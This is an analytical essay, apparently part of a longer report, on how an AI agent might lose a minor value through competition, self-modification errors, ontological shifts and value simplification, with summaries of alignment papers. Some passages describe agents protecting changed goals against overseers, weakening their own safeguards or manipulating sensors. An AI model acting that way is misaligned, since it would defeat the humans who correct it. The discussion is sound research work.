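Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, built a mathematical model in which selection determines how colonists behave. A "seed" lands at an oasis, such as a star, and starts a colony that launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists' values differ or can change, each colony decides for itself, and the process runs long enough for the fastest lineages to dominate the frontier.

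Let R be the resources a colony can spend on seeds, C the cost of each seed, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey on average. At the very edge of the wave, where almost every oasis is free, the expected number of new colonies is

G = R / (C·A).

If G were above 1, a lineage could launch its seeds a little earlier or send them a little farther, still maintain its numbers, and pull ahead of the leading edge. So at a stable edge G equals 1, meaning that on average only one seed from each oasis founds a new colony.

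This leaves no surplus for anything else. Suppose a colony could launch 1,000 seeds, of which one would survive, but it spends 1% of its resources on something like a reef. It launches 990 seeds, and G falls to 0.99. If its descendants do the same, the lineage has 37% of its original expected size after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000. The lineage could keep G at 1 by letting each colony grow longer before launching, but then it would fall behind the edge.

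Most colonised space eventually lies far behind the frontier, where the result also depends on the assumption in Hanson's equation that colonists value a successful landing only for the later landings it leads to. Stragglers therefore hurry to catch up instead of settling down to enjoy what they have. But selection at the frontier rewards fast travel whatever the motive, and a colonist may travel fast for the sake of something other than later landings.

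### Compete first, spend later

Carl Shulman used this gap in a 2012 reply, the first argument of its kind that Assadi knows of. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the last accessible galaxies and only then start producing welfare.

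In the meantime they need only carry the instruction. A probe able to cross space and build more probes needs an AI, star charts and technical records, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Directives to produce welfare later might add a billionth to this. The rest of the probe could outweigh its data storage by orders of magnitude, so Shulman suggested that the directives might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and chance variations in the distances between stars would matter far more than that. These are guesses about machines that nobody has designed, but even if they were wrong by a factor of a million, the Eudaimonians would lose only a millionth of their speed.

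Shulman conceded that any speed penalty would be too large if unclaimed resources were unlimited. If the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, a penalty of one trillionth gives the Locusts a lead of 10 light-years after 10 trillion light-years of travel. After a trillion trillion light-years, the lead is a trillion light-years, and the Locusts can enclose their rivals and take virtually everything beyond. But because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years can be reached, so the race ends long before this happens.

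He also expected copying errors to matter much less than in biology, because computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes. Like the Locusts, the Eudaimonians would waste some resources on speed at first, but they would have less reason to do so as the accessible universe filled up, and no reason to burn the last oases.

Hanson agreed in a comment that patient competitors could save a large share of the resources in this way, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter listed further assumptions: that no mutant within the colonising front does better, that somebody bothers to build such probes, and that the settlers can defend an oasis efficiently. Shulman replied that it would be easier to rally support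 for a project that promised something people value than for one that only replicated. On defence, he thought settlers could at least use up their resources on what they valued before an attacker crossed interstellar space. The commenter concluded that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

Defence seems to matter most, because without it there may never be a safe time to start spending resources on what the agent values. The argument also applies only to values that can wait. A civilisation that wants happy people to exist loses little by creating them later. But a station that wants one particular reef to live cannot let it die during the race and tend it afterwards. It has to keep using resources to run the reef-care module, not just store a few bytes of instructions.

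### Copying a rival's strategy

A more general version of the reply does not depend on space travel. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano supposes that people control 99% of the world's resources and that unaligned AI, whose goals are not theirs, controls 1%. He credits Jessica Taylor with an argument from symmetry. If people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people as a whole should keep 99%.

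The argument depends on what Christiano (2019) calls the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous one that gains them about as much "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it.

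Christiano offered this as an assumption for use in arguments, and he was interested in how it could fail. He found alignment the most salient failure, because people may not know how to build an AI that gathers influence for them as well as an unaligned AI gathers it for its own ends. People may also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. And they may invest less in the distant future because they care less about it than the AI does.

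He thought this last difference might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. For example, if people spent nine tenths of their 99% on the present and the AI invested its whole 1%, people would start the long-run competition with 9.9 units to the AI's 1, or 91% of the total. If both sides then grew at the same rate, people's share would stay at 91%. The reef-keepers on the crowded seabed fare much worse, although their handicap is only 1%, because it applies again in every generation.

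Wei Dai, a commenter, was less reassured. He worried that if people would on reflection give the long term much more weight, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value. Speed might also matter for its own sake, so gaining equal influence later might not make up for the lost time. He saw a deeper tension in AI systems that defer to their users' short-term preferences, because users make mistakes and cannot always understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, such as a wish to acquire flexible influence and stay in control of it. An AI serving those preferences could use all the information available to unaligned systems about which resources were worth having.

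Agents with lesser values face another obstacle, because some winning strategies destroy something they value. If the fastest way to map the bay is to quarry the reef for sonar masts, a station that also values the reef cannot use that method, however clever it is, unlike a station that values only the map.

### What one agent would give up to survive

An agent that foresees such a competition may decide to drop the value itself. Suppose the station survives with probability p if it keeps the reef and then gets 100 points. If it cuts the reef from its values, it survives with probability q and gets 90. If it does not survive, it gets nothing. It should cut the reef only if

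90q > 100p, or q/p > 1.11.

So cutting the reef has to raise the station's chance of survival by more than about 11% of its current value. A station with a 10% chance would need just over 11%, and one with an 80% chance would need almost 89%. A station that already has more than a 90% chance should never make the trade. If mapping has lexical priority, the station should cut the reef for any improvement in its expected mapping score.

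A small advantage can pass the threshold if it accumulates. Suppose the station must survive repeated rounds of competition, and cutting its value for the reef raises its chance of surviving each round by 1% of the present level. The station should keep that value if there are 10 rounds, which make q/p 1.105, but cut it if there are 11, which make q/p 1.116.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that failure brings nothing. An agent has less reason to give up a lesser value when its competitors share its main goal. If a rival that takes over the site would also map the bay, the station's main goal does not depend entirely on its own survival. Suppose the rival's map would be worth 60 points to the station. Keeping the reef is then worth 100p + 60(1 − p), and cutting it is worth 90q + 60(1 − q), so the threshold for q/p rises from 1.11 to 1.33. If the rival's map would be worth the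 full 90 points, cutting the reef is worth 90 whatever happens, while keeping it is worth 90 + 10p. The station should then never cut the reef, because the reef is the only thing its survival would add.

### Suspending a value and restoring it

The station could also keep valuing the reef but stop tending it until the competition is over. Let r be its chance of survival if it does this, and s the chance that, if it survives, it resumes reef care and finds a reef worth saving. Suspending care is then worth r(90 + 10s). With p = 0.70, q = 0.80, r = 0.79 and s = 0.5, continuing reef care is worth 70 points, cutting the value 72, and suspending care about 75. Cutting the value would be better only if r fell below about 0.76, for instance because a vital ally insisted on inspecting the station's goals.

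If the reef stays in its utility function throughout, the station does not have to promise itself anything, but knowing when to stop competing is difficult. If energy invested in mapping grows by 5% a year, and a unit of energy would help the reef as much later as now, waiting one more year always looks better. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid endless delay because the reachable universe is finite. Without such a limit, agents may survive with their inclinations suppressed forever, a possibility Bostrom mentions in passing.

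If the station removes the reef from its utility function, someone else has to put it back. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent gives others it trusts the power to reverse a change it would not have approved beforehand. An upload might appoint a copy of itself as overseer, with authority to undo its changes within a set period. Assadi similarly suggests that if the goals of AI systems drift, it may be possible to reset them to an earlier state.

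Such a pact holds only if the overseer still values the reef when the competition ends and is strong enough to act against the station, which by then has a reason to protect its new goal. The overseer must also use few enough resources that the station can keep up with rivals that have no overseer. Keeping the original clause is usually simpler. A pact is worth the extra effort mainly when the station has to convince others that it has really changed, but they could distrust it if they see that it plans to change back.

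### What selection needs

Competition will remove a lesser value if the value puts its holders at a real competitive disadvantage that they cannot postpone, some agents hold it and others don't, agents pass this difference on, the process has enough time, and nobody coordinates to stop it.

Some values have no cost. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that regards high fertility as a divine blessing and whose women have nine children on average. Selection can also produce very unlikely results. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved more than once. But wings helped their owners, and selection does not favor a value that people prize if it gives its holders no advantage.

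When a value does put its holders at a disadvantage, they can often reduce the disadvantage by waiting. If the reef-keepers on the crowded seabed fell behind their competitors by a trillionth per generation instead of 1%, their share would take about 4.6 trillion generations to fall from 99% to half. So Shulman's comparison matters even if his figures are far too optimistic.

If all 1,000 stations were reef-keepers and copied themselves perfectly, there would be no differences between their values for selection to act on. Assadi thinks that advanced AI might come close to this, because it could correct errors in its stored values and would not have to die and leave its work to successors who disagreed. But perfect copying does not prevent selection if some stations are map-only at the start, and the ten in the seabed example are enough for selection to occur.

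Selection also needs conditions to stay the same for long enough. After 50 generations the reef-keepers would still hold 984 of the 1,000 sites, and a new kind of sonar might then put them ahead. Assadi suggests that fast technological change similarly protects disadvantageous practices today, and that this protection may end if technology stagnates. Lasting institutions could also stop selection. The essays in MacAskill's series argue that choices made in the near future could have lasting effects on the long-run future. If those choices fixed the values of the dominant agents, selection among them would stop, but the agents making the choices might already have lost the costly value.

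Agents can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who limited their own numbers in the 1970s, drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them, with no outside power to enforce the rules. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the mix of future "personalities" depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Agents that can defend themselves with little effort may not need to coordinate at all. Foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them.

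Assadi combines these possibilities into a lower bound on the probability of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The bound is the chance of no world government, times the chance of no strong coordination in that case, times the chance that defence has no strong advantage if both are missing. With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, it comes to 21%. The calculation assumes that humanity survives and that competition is certain to prevail when all three safeguards are absent. Shulman's argument gives a reason to question the second assumption where agents can postpone acting on their values, because those that compete hard now may still spend what they win on what they originally valued.

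## How repeated self-modification can lose a value by error

A station with no competitors can still lose its concern for the reef if it rewrites itself many times and makes mistakes. Theorem 16 rules this out only for an agent that always picks the best action and knows what each self-modification will do. Everitt and colleagues wanted later work to relax the assumption about knowledge. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps most of the model and works out how much an agent can lose if it is only nearly rational.

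### Four kinds of nearly rational agent

Tětek and colleagues consider four imperfections:

- An *ε-optimizer* may pick an action whose expected discounted utility is up to ε below that of the best one.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent optimises perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to its next observation are wrong by up to ε.
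- An *ε-impatient* agent optimises perfectly, but discounts the future more steeply than it should.

If γ is 0.99, the most an agent can collect is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points.

Misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents do not get worse over time. Each has slightly wrong knowledge but chooses perfectly given that knowledge, so Theorem 16 applies to them. They never adopt a successor that is worse by their own standards, so their original error stays the same size.

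The fixed loss can still be large. With ε = 0.01, a misaligned agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 points, but the bound for an ignorant agent is 99.5. One of the paper's constructions shows how a small error can cause a large loss. In it, a single bad observation permanently ends all utility. The agent thinks that each of two actions carries a 1% risk of this at every step, when one is safe and the other carries a 2% risk. It has no reason to prefer the safe one, and if it always takes the risky one, it collects only about 33 points on average.

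Impatience can be almost as harmful. At γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps account for half the utility an agent can get, so the agent is nearly indifferent between a plan that yields utility only during those steps and one that yields it only afterwards. If the correct γ is 0.995, the early plan is worth about 58 points and the late one about 142.

### How the loss can grow

An ε-optimizer can get worse because it may build a successor that is less careful than itself. A loss of δ points that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)·δ at the first step. The first agent can accept anything that counts for no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). Nor can an agent lose more than the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). Theorem 7 therefore bounds the expected loss at step t by

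min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold every 229 steps. It reaches 1 point after about 460 steps and the maximum of 100 after about 917. An agent with the same tolerance that could not modify itself would never lose more than 0.01. If ε is zero, the possible loss is also zero, which recovers Theorem 16.

Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that comes very close to this bound. It begins a chain of successors, each of which installs the next. The first 917 act perfectly, and all the later ones take the worst action available. Valued at the first step, the chain's losses after step 917 total just under 0.01 points, so starting the chain is within the first agent's tolerance.

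More careful optimisation delays the loss but does not prevent it. Cutting ε by a factor of 100, to 0.0001, postpones the total loss by only about 458 steps. Steeper discounting makes it happen sooner. If γ is 0.9, the agent can lose all 10 of its possible points after about 67 steps.

Someone who really does value the future at a discount has little reason to worry, because the disaster amounts to a loss of 0.01 points after discounting. Tětek and colleagues explain that the result matters to designers who care about the long run and added a discount only because their agent could not otherwise calculate what to do.

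The result is also a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every ε-optimizer will perform this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any step and that no human operator can correct it. They also put a strict limit on the size of its errors, whereas a more realistic model might make large errors possible but rare. They suspect that many realistic models would show similar growth, but say that this needs checking.

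### Why a lesser value may be more exposed

Tětek and colleagues do not discuss lesser values, so this is an inference from their model. In the station example, if mapping yields up to 0.9 points per step and the reef up to 0.1, then at γ = 0.99 they are worth 90 and 10 points in total. A successor that ignores the reef from step t onwards loses 10γ^(t−1) points, as the first station values them. This loss is within a tolerance of 0.01 if the successor starts ignoring the reef after about 690 steps. For mapping, the loss is within the same tolerance after about 907 steps.

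A value worth 1 point in total could be lost after about 460 steps, and one worth less than 0.01 could be lost in the first rewrite. So a value with a small weight can be lost sooner, but the main goal can be lost too. Weight makes a sharp difference only when the whole value is worth less than the agent's margin of error.

Values that rarely apply are at greater risk. The bound in Theorem 7 is an average over everything the agent might observe, and the loss after one particular observation can be far larger. Suppose an observation has a one-in-10,000 chance of coming first, and the successor would act as badly as possible forever after seeing it. The successor would then lose 99 points, but the expected loss is only 0.0099, so the first agent can accept this successor immediately. If a warm current had a one-in-1,000 chance of arriving at the start, the station could accept a successor that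 would let the reef die if the current came, because the expected loss is at most 0.01.

A random fault in the station's memory is as likely to damage the map clause as a reef clause of the same length. But the reef clause, as the lesser value, is in more danger if the station checks its clauses in proportion to what is at stake, as in the earlier example where it rationally left the reef clause unchecked.

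Strictly, the agent in this model changes its policy and not its utility function, so what it loses is conduct that serves the reef.

### Whether an agent can trust its successor

The station might try to avoid such errors by requiring a proof that each successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a difficulty with this in their 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which build successors that build further successors. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* covers how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep similar goals. If they all reason in the same logical system, an agent that trusts a successor must have a proof that whatever the successor concludes will be true.

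The station takes an action only after proving in its logical system, T, that the action is safe for both the map and the reef. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general principle that any action proved safe in T is safe.

Löb's theorem prevents this. It states that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. T can therefore prove that implication only for statements it can prove anyway. If it could prove the implication for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent cannot even affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before the modification, let alone a successor's.

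The station could build a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if T can prove that system sound. But that successor would have to use a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation would lose reasoning power.

There are ways around this. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power set at the start. The problem also becomes much easier if the successor only reasons and the first agent does the acting, because the first agent then has to accept only one judgement at a time. This second approach would not help a station send a craft into a trench beyond radio contact, where the craft would have to act on its own.

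A station that requires proof before each rewrite but cannot find one would stay as it was, like a Gödel machine, and keep its reef clause, so Löb's theorem does not itself remove any values. The station could lose the clause by error if it accepted rewrites on weaker evidence. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of losing the clause unnoticed, the clause has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. With a one-in-a-million chance of loss per rewrite, its chance of surviving all 1,000 rises to 99.9%.

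*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned working note, gives a more hopeful result for one recent model of tiling. In that model, an agent's error in predicting its later self's choices carries over into its judgement of a self-modification without growing. The note adds that this does not guarantee successful tiling, and that the error will remain an obstacle unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The result is weak evidence that errors need not grow exponentially in every model.

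### When the world turns out to be different

An agent can also lose a value when its goals stay exactly as written but its model of the world improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. Until it translates its goal into the new model's terms, it cannot tell which states it prefers.

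The station might begin with a model in which a reef is simply alive or dead. It then learns that a coral is an animal with algae living inside it, and that the animal can lose its algae in overheated water and survive for a while without them. The reef clause gives 10 points to a living reef but does not mention this condition, called bleaching, so the station could count a bleached reef as alive, dead or something in between.

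De Blanc proposes a mechanical way to translate a goal from an agent's old model to its new one. The agent looks for two mappings between the states of the models, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. It then gives each new state the utility of the old state or states it corresponds to.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can tell when it is at either end, but the places in between look alike. It then discovers that there are five places. He ran a computer search ten times from random starting values. The search found several different solutions, and the best one matched the old ends to the new ends. In that solution, the new middle place corresponded about equally to the old second and third places. The agent's goal was unchanged, with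 a utility of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

A second goal might not have been translated as accurately. If the agent had also given 1 point to standing in the second place from the left, the same translation would give 1 point to the second of the five places and about half a point to the middle one. The agent could then get about half the value by standing in a place its designers may never have intended. The value spreads across two places because the agent cannot see which inner place it is in, not because the goal has a small weight. The same would happen to the main goal if it were the second place and the lesser goal were the right-hand end. Weight might matter indirectly, if an agent put less work into translating goals that contribute little.

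The method works only for models with a finite number of states and an unchanged set of sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says he meant it only as a start on the problem. He also suggests that programmers could translate the goal into a family of possible models before switching the agent on. This would prevent a crisis only if the agent later adopted a model from that family.

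Designers could avoid the problem by defining utility only in terms of the agent's sensor reports, because the set of possible reports stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent might then manipulate its sensors instead of changing the world, as in the earlier reef camera example. Hibbard proposes stating the goal as a specification, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. The station would then search its new model for something that fits the description of a reef. A vague description might still fit several things or none.

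### Would a cautious agent leave itself alone?

An agent that understood these risks might decline to modify itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because an improved system would threaten the original the same way a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would threaten people.

In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips considers building a more capable one. If the first AI's objective rewards it only for clips it makes itself, giving the new AI a copy of that objective creates a rival for the same metal. The two could instead share a single objective function, but a system does not always learn the goal that its training rewards. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, and its successor may discover casting and value that. He cites an AI that was rewarded for opening chests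 with keys. Its training environment always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Such learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, and with present methods an AI would find its own goals as hard to read as people find them. This limits how well copying with error correction can protect a value. It preserves the value when the successor is a copy, but if a system improves itself by further training, the training changes the system.

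According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a successor with its own goals. He thinks it will probably recognise the risk first and solve alignment last. Most people can follow the argument that a powerful AI might have the wrong goals, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level capability, "at least if AIs have their way". That condition makes the prediction hard to test, because human developers can keep improving AI systems whatever those systems would choose.

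Three of the six possible orders lead to immediate, unlimited self-improvement. In all three, the AI can already align a successor by the time it can both improve itself and recognise the risk. Salib considers these three orders unlikely. If alignment were that easy, people would probably solve it too.

If he is right, caution would protect main goals better than lesser ones. Suppose a rewrite would add 3 points to the station's map. If it carried a 10% risk of losing the map clause, the expected loss would be up to 9 points, so the station should refuse. If it carried a 10% risk of losing only the reef clause, the expected loss would be at most 1 point, so the station should go ahead. After seven rewrites of the second kind, the station would more likely than not have lost the reef clause, even though it weighed the risk correctly each time.

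*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, argues, contrary to Salib, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that being smarter is useful in this way. The two disagree about whether the benefit exceeds the risk, and the answer can differ from one change to the next.

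The station could run the same programs on faster processors. Salib calls this a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement, but adds that a much faster mind would face different problems and might develop new priorities. An AI could also make exact copies of itself to work in parallel. Salib argues that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended, and that copies become rivals if each wants to do the work itself. Two stations that both simply wanted the reef to live would not have this conflict. But Salib expects AIs to commonly want to do the work themselves, because training has to reward a system for what it does and not for what happens anywhere in the world.

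Checking a successor against one simple goal is also easier than checking it against many. An agent with few values could therefore improve itself with more confidence than an agent with many. If cautious agents with many values held back from improving themselves while simpler ones did not, the simpler ones might gain the advantage, and values would disappear by selection instead of by drift. Salib discusses the related worry that AI systems might improve themselves because they are in an arms race. He thinks they could cooperate better than people do, since there may be few of them at first and they may be able to show one another their code.

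An AI might also protect its values by changing itself in small steps and stopping as soon as they begin to shift. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, petersalib replies that an AI whose goals had already changed would want to keep the new ones. It would therefore have to predict the shift just before it happened, and he is not sure that it could.

Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge might not help, because the agent could make the same errors when reasoning about them.

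### Losing the ability to learn from correction

People could correct mistakes that the station cannot find itself, as long as it can still learn from a limited number of corrections. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a condition under which self-modification provably preserves this kind of learning. It defines a "utility-learning tension", in which an edit can raise an agent's utility on the evidence the agent has while undermining the conditions the agent needs for learning.

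The condition concerns the capacity of a family of rules, measured as the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the station uses the sign of a polynomial to sort sites along a line into healthy and sick. A polynomial of degree 9 can reproduce any pattern of labels at ten sites, so a perfect fit to ten labels gives no assurance that it will label an eleventh site correctly. The station may still keep raising the degree, because each increase improves the fit to the labels it has.

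According to their Theorem 1, a self-modifying learner is guaranteed to come close to the best available rule, given enough data from any fixed source, if and only if the combined set of rules that its modifications could ever reach has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because the combined set may still have unlimited capacity.

Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate safeguard. The agent accepts an edit only if it reduces errors on separate test data by a set margin and the new rules stay within a family of limited capacity fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted edit lowers the true error rate by at least a fixed amount, τ, which limits the number of edits. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best possible rate is 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 edits. Fewer edits would mean fewer chances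 to lose a value by accident, though the theorem does not deal with values.

An agent might gain by weakening the gates, so they need protection, and that protection needs protecting in turn. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. They also assume that the data are independent samples from a source that never changes, which is rarely true for an agent acting in the world. They acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts.

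Their theorem is about accuracy, so if the test data covered only mapping, the station could pass both gates and still have lost its concern for the reef. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same framework to safety training. It treats human feedback as another signal an agent has to learn from, and argues that a finite amount of feedback may no longer generalise if self-edits can increase capacity without limit. A lesser value may be more at risk than a main one, because engineers are likely to send fewer corrections about it.

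Some coding agents already edit their own code, and their designers favour edits that raise scores on programming benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these scores do not match an agent's potential for further self-improvement. A benchmark can therefore be a poor guide even to this potential, which would help with any goal, and it does not protect a value that it does not measure.

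## Whether making values consistent removes the lesser ones

An agent may also revise its values because they conflict. Many writers on AI have expected capable agents to end up with one consistent utility function, because others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. If becoming consistent meant having fewer values, the reef would be in danger even at a station with plenty of energy, no competitors and no errors in its memory.

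### Circular preferences

Suppose the station scores survey plans on coverage, accuracy and reef health, but the engineers gave it no weights for these criteria. It prefers one plan to another if the first scores better on at least two of the three.

| Plan | Coverage | Accuracy | Reef |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The station prefers plan A to B because A does better on coverage and the reef, B to C because B does better on coverage and accuracy, and C to A because C does better on accuracy and the reef. If it has A, it will spend a unit of energy to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to switch back to A. This cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, leaves the station with the plan it started with and three units less energy.

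Fixed weights stop the money pump. If coverage has a weight of 5, accuracy 4 and the reef 1, then A scores 21, B 23 and C 16, so the station will never pay to swap B for A or C. Its utility function still includes all three values. Deleting the reef would also have removed the circular preference, but so would deleting coverage, and with fixed weights the station can keep both.

Consistency does require the station to trade its values at the same rate in every decision. Suppose two patches of reef are equally healthy. When the station plans its routes, it gives up 12 mapping points to save one patch. When it divides its energy, it lets the other patch die to save 4 points. It has given up 12 points to keep one patch alive, when it could have given up only 4. A single rate of 10 points per patch would have prevented this waste, as would a rate of 1, at which both patches die, or 20, at which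 both live. Becoming consistent can therefore help or harm the reef. The rate may vary with the amounts of map and reef, as in a logarithmic utility function, but not with which of the station's programs makes the decision.

The pressure to be consistent may also be weaker than people have assumed. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents must waste resources unless they maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It does not show that an agent loses anything by violating an axiom.

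Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) tries to fill this gap by arguing that agents can be exploited if they violate certain axioms. Gustafsson claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for the first three axioms, but not for continuity. A lexical ranking violates continuity, so these arguments give a station that ranks any gain in mapping above the reef little reason to change its ranking.

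### How a general value absorbs narrower ones

Consistency does not limit how many values an agent can have, but a preference for simplicity might. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo compares this to how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. An agent revising its values balances simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping what it already cares about, much as scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data.

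One of his examples is a person who values honesty for its own sake and then becomes a utilitarian. Suppose Anna values honesty, kindness and loyalty, each for its own sake. She notices that all three usually make people's lives go better, and she comes to value only people's welfare. Her conduct barely changes, because lies usually do harm. Then a dying man asks her whether his estranged son has written. The son has not, and nobody would ever find out if she lied. Before the change, Anna would have counted the lie as bad in itself and weighed that against the comfort it gave. Now she values honesty only for its effects, and she lies because this lie would do only good.

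The same thing could happen to the reef. Suppose the station cares separately about the reef, worth 10 points, a seagrass meadow, worth 6, and a seal colony, worth 4. They happen to contain 1,000, 600 and 400 tonnes of living matter. A single rule, one point for every 100 tonnes, gives the same total in every situation the station has met so far. The rule is shorter than the three clauses and also covers kelp, which they did not mention, so the station adopts it. Later, the station could clear the reef and grow 1,500 tonnes of kelp there. It goes ahead because this is a gain of 5 points under the new rule, even though it would have been a loss of 10 under the old clauses.

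Ngo gives several reasons to expect AI systems to simplify their values in this way. The usual methods for training neural networks already favour simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps a network apply its skills to new tasks. If developers reward an AI for explaining its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions it can explain quickly. Broad values also make some decisions easier. People who follow many separate rules can argue at length about what to do when two rules conflict, whereas a utilitarian at least knows what to calculate and can save time by using rules of thumb.

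Ngo also gives reasons to expect less systematisation in AI systems than in people. Training changes a network gradually, and developers may make core values hard to change because they want reliable behaviour. Large networks have more capacity than human brains, so they have less need to simplify. Even people mainly systematise their moral views, and rarely feel the need to find one principle behind their tastes in food. Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative.

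An agent may be more likely to discard a value that fits under no general principle than one that does. Ngo imagines an agent with N values that replaces all but one of them with a single principle. The remaining value is then disproportionately complex, and the agent could become much simpler by discarding it. Suppose the station has five values, each of which takes 200 bits to describe, and it replaces four of them with a principle that takes 250. The fifth value's share of the total rises from 20% to 44%, but discarding it saves 200 bits in either case. If training penalises total complexity, the station therefore has no more reason to drop the fifth value than before. Ngo's argument works only if the pressure to simplify depends on the value's share of the total.

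Training can also make values narrower. In another of Ngo's examples, an AI that values resources in general goes through further training in which money is the only resource. Valuing money earns just as much reward there, and if that value is simpler, the general one may disappear. A station trained beside one reef might similarly lose a general concern for sea life and keep only a concern for that reef.

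### Why an agent might refuse to generalise

A commenter on *Value systematization* asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about W, even if W neatly explains all three, since the change brings no benefit by the agent's present values. The agent could use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, as long as it occasionally checked that W still served X, Y and Z. The commenter thought that people end up caring about W because they forget it was a shortcut, and that an ideal agent would not forget.

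This is the goal-preservation argument applied to simplification. The station can estimate the effects of its plans in tonnes of living matter and still consult its reef clause before clearing the reef. If it foresees the kelp farm, it will expect to lose 10 points by adopting the new rule.

Ngo replied that keeping the old values unchanged may not be possible, because they are often too vague to decide a particular case. Before Darwin, people thought of organisms as well fitted to their surroundings, but the idea had no clear meaning until evolutionary theory gave it one. Similarly, someone with two conflicting moral rules may have no way to choose between them until they adopt a broader principle. Ngo expects highly capable minds to notice and correct the parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

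His reply explains why an agent would add to its values, but not why the addition should replace the existing ones. Another commenter suggested that someone whose rules conflict could record which rule wins in that situation, much as chess experts learn more and more exceptions to their principles. If the station has no rule for kelp, it can add one and keep the reef clause. It needs the simpler rule only if it values simplicity for its own sake, or if training favours simplicity regardless of what the station would choose.

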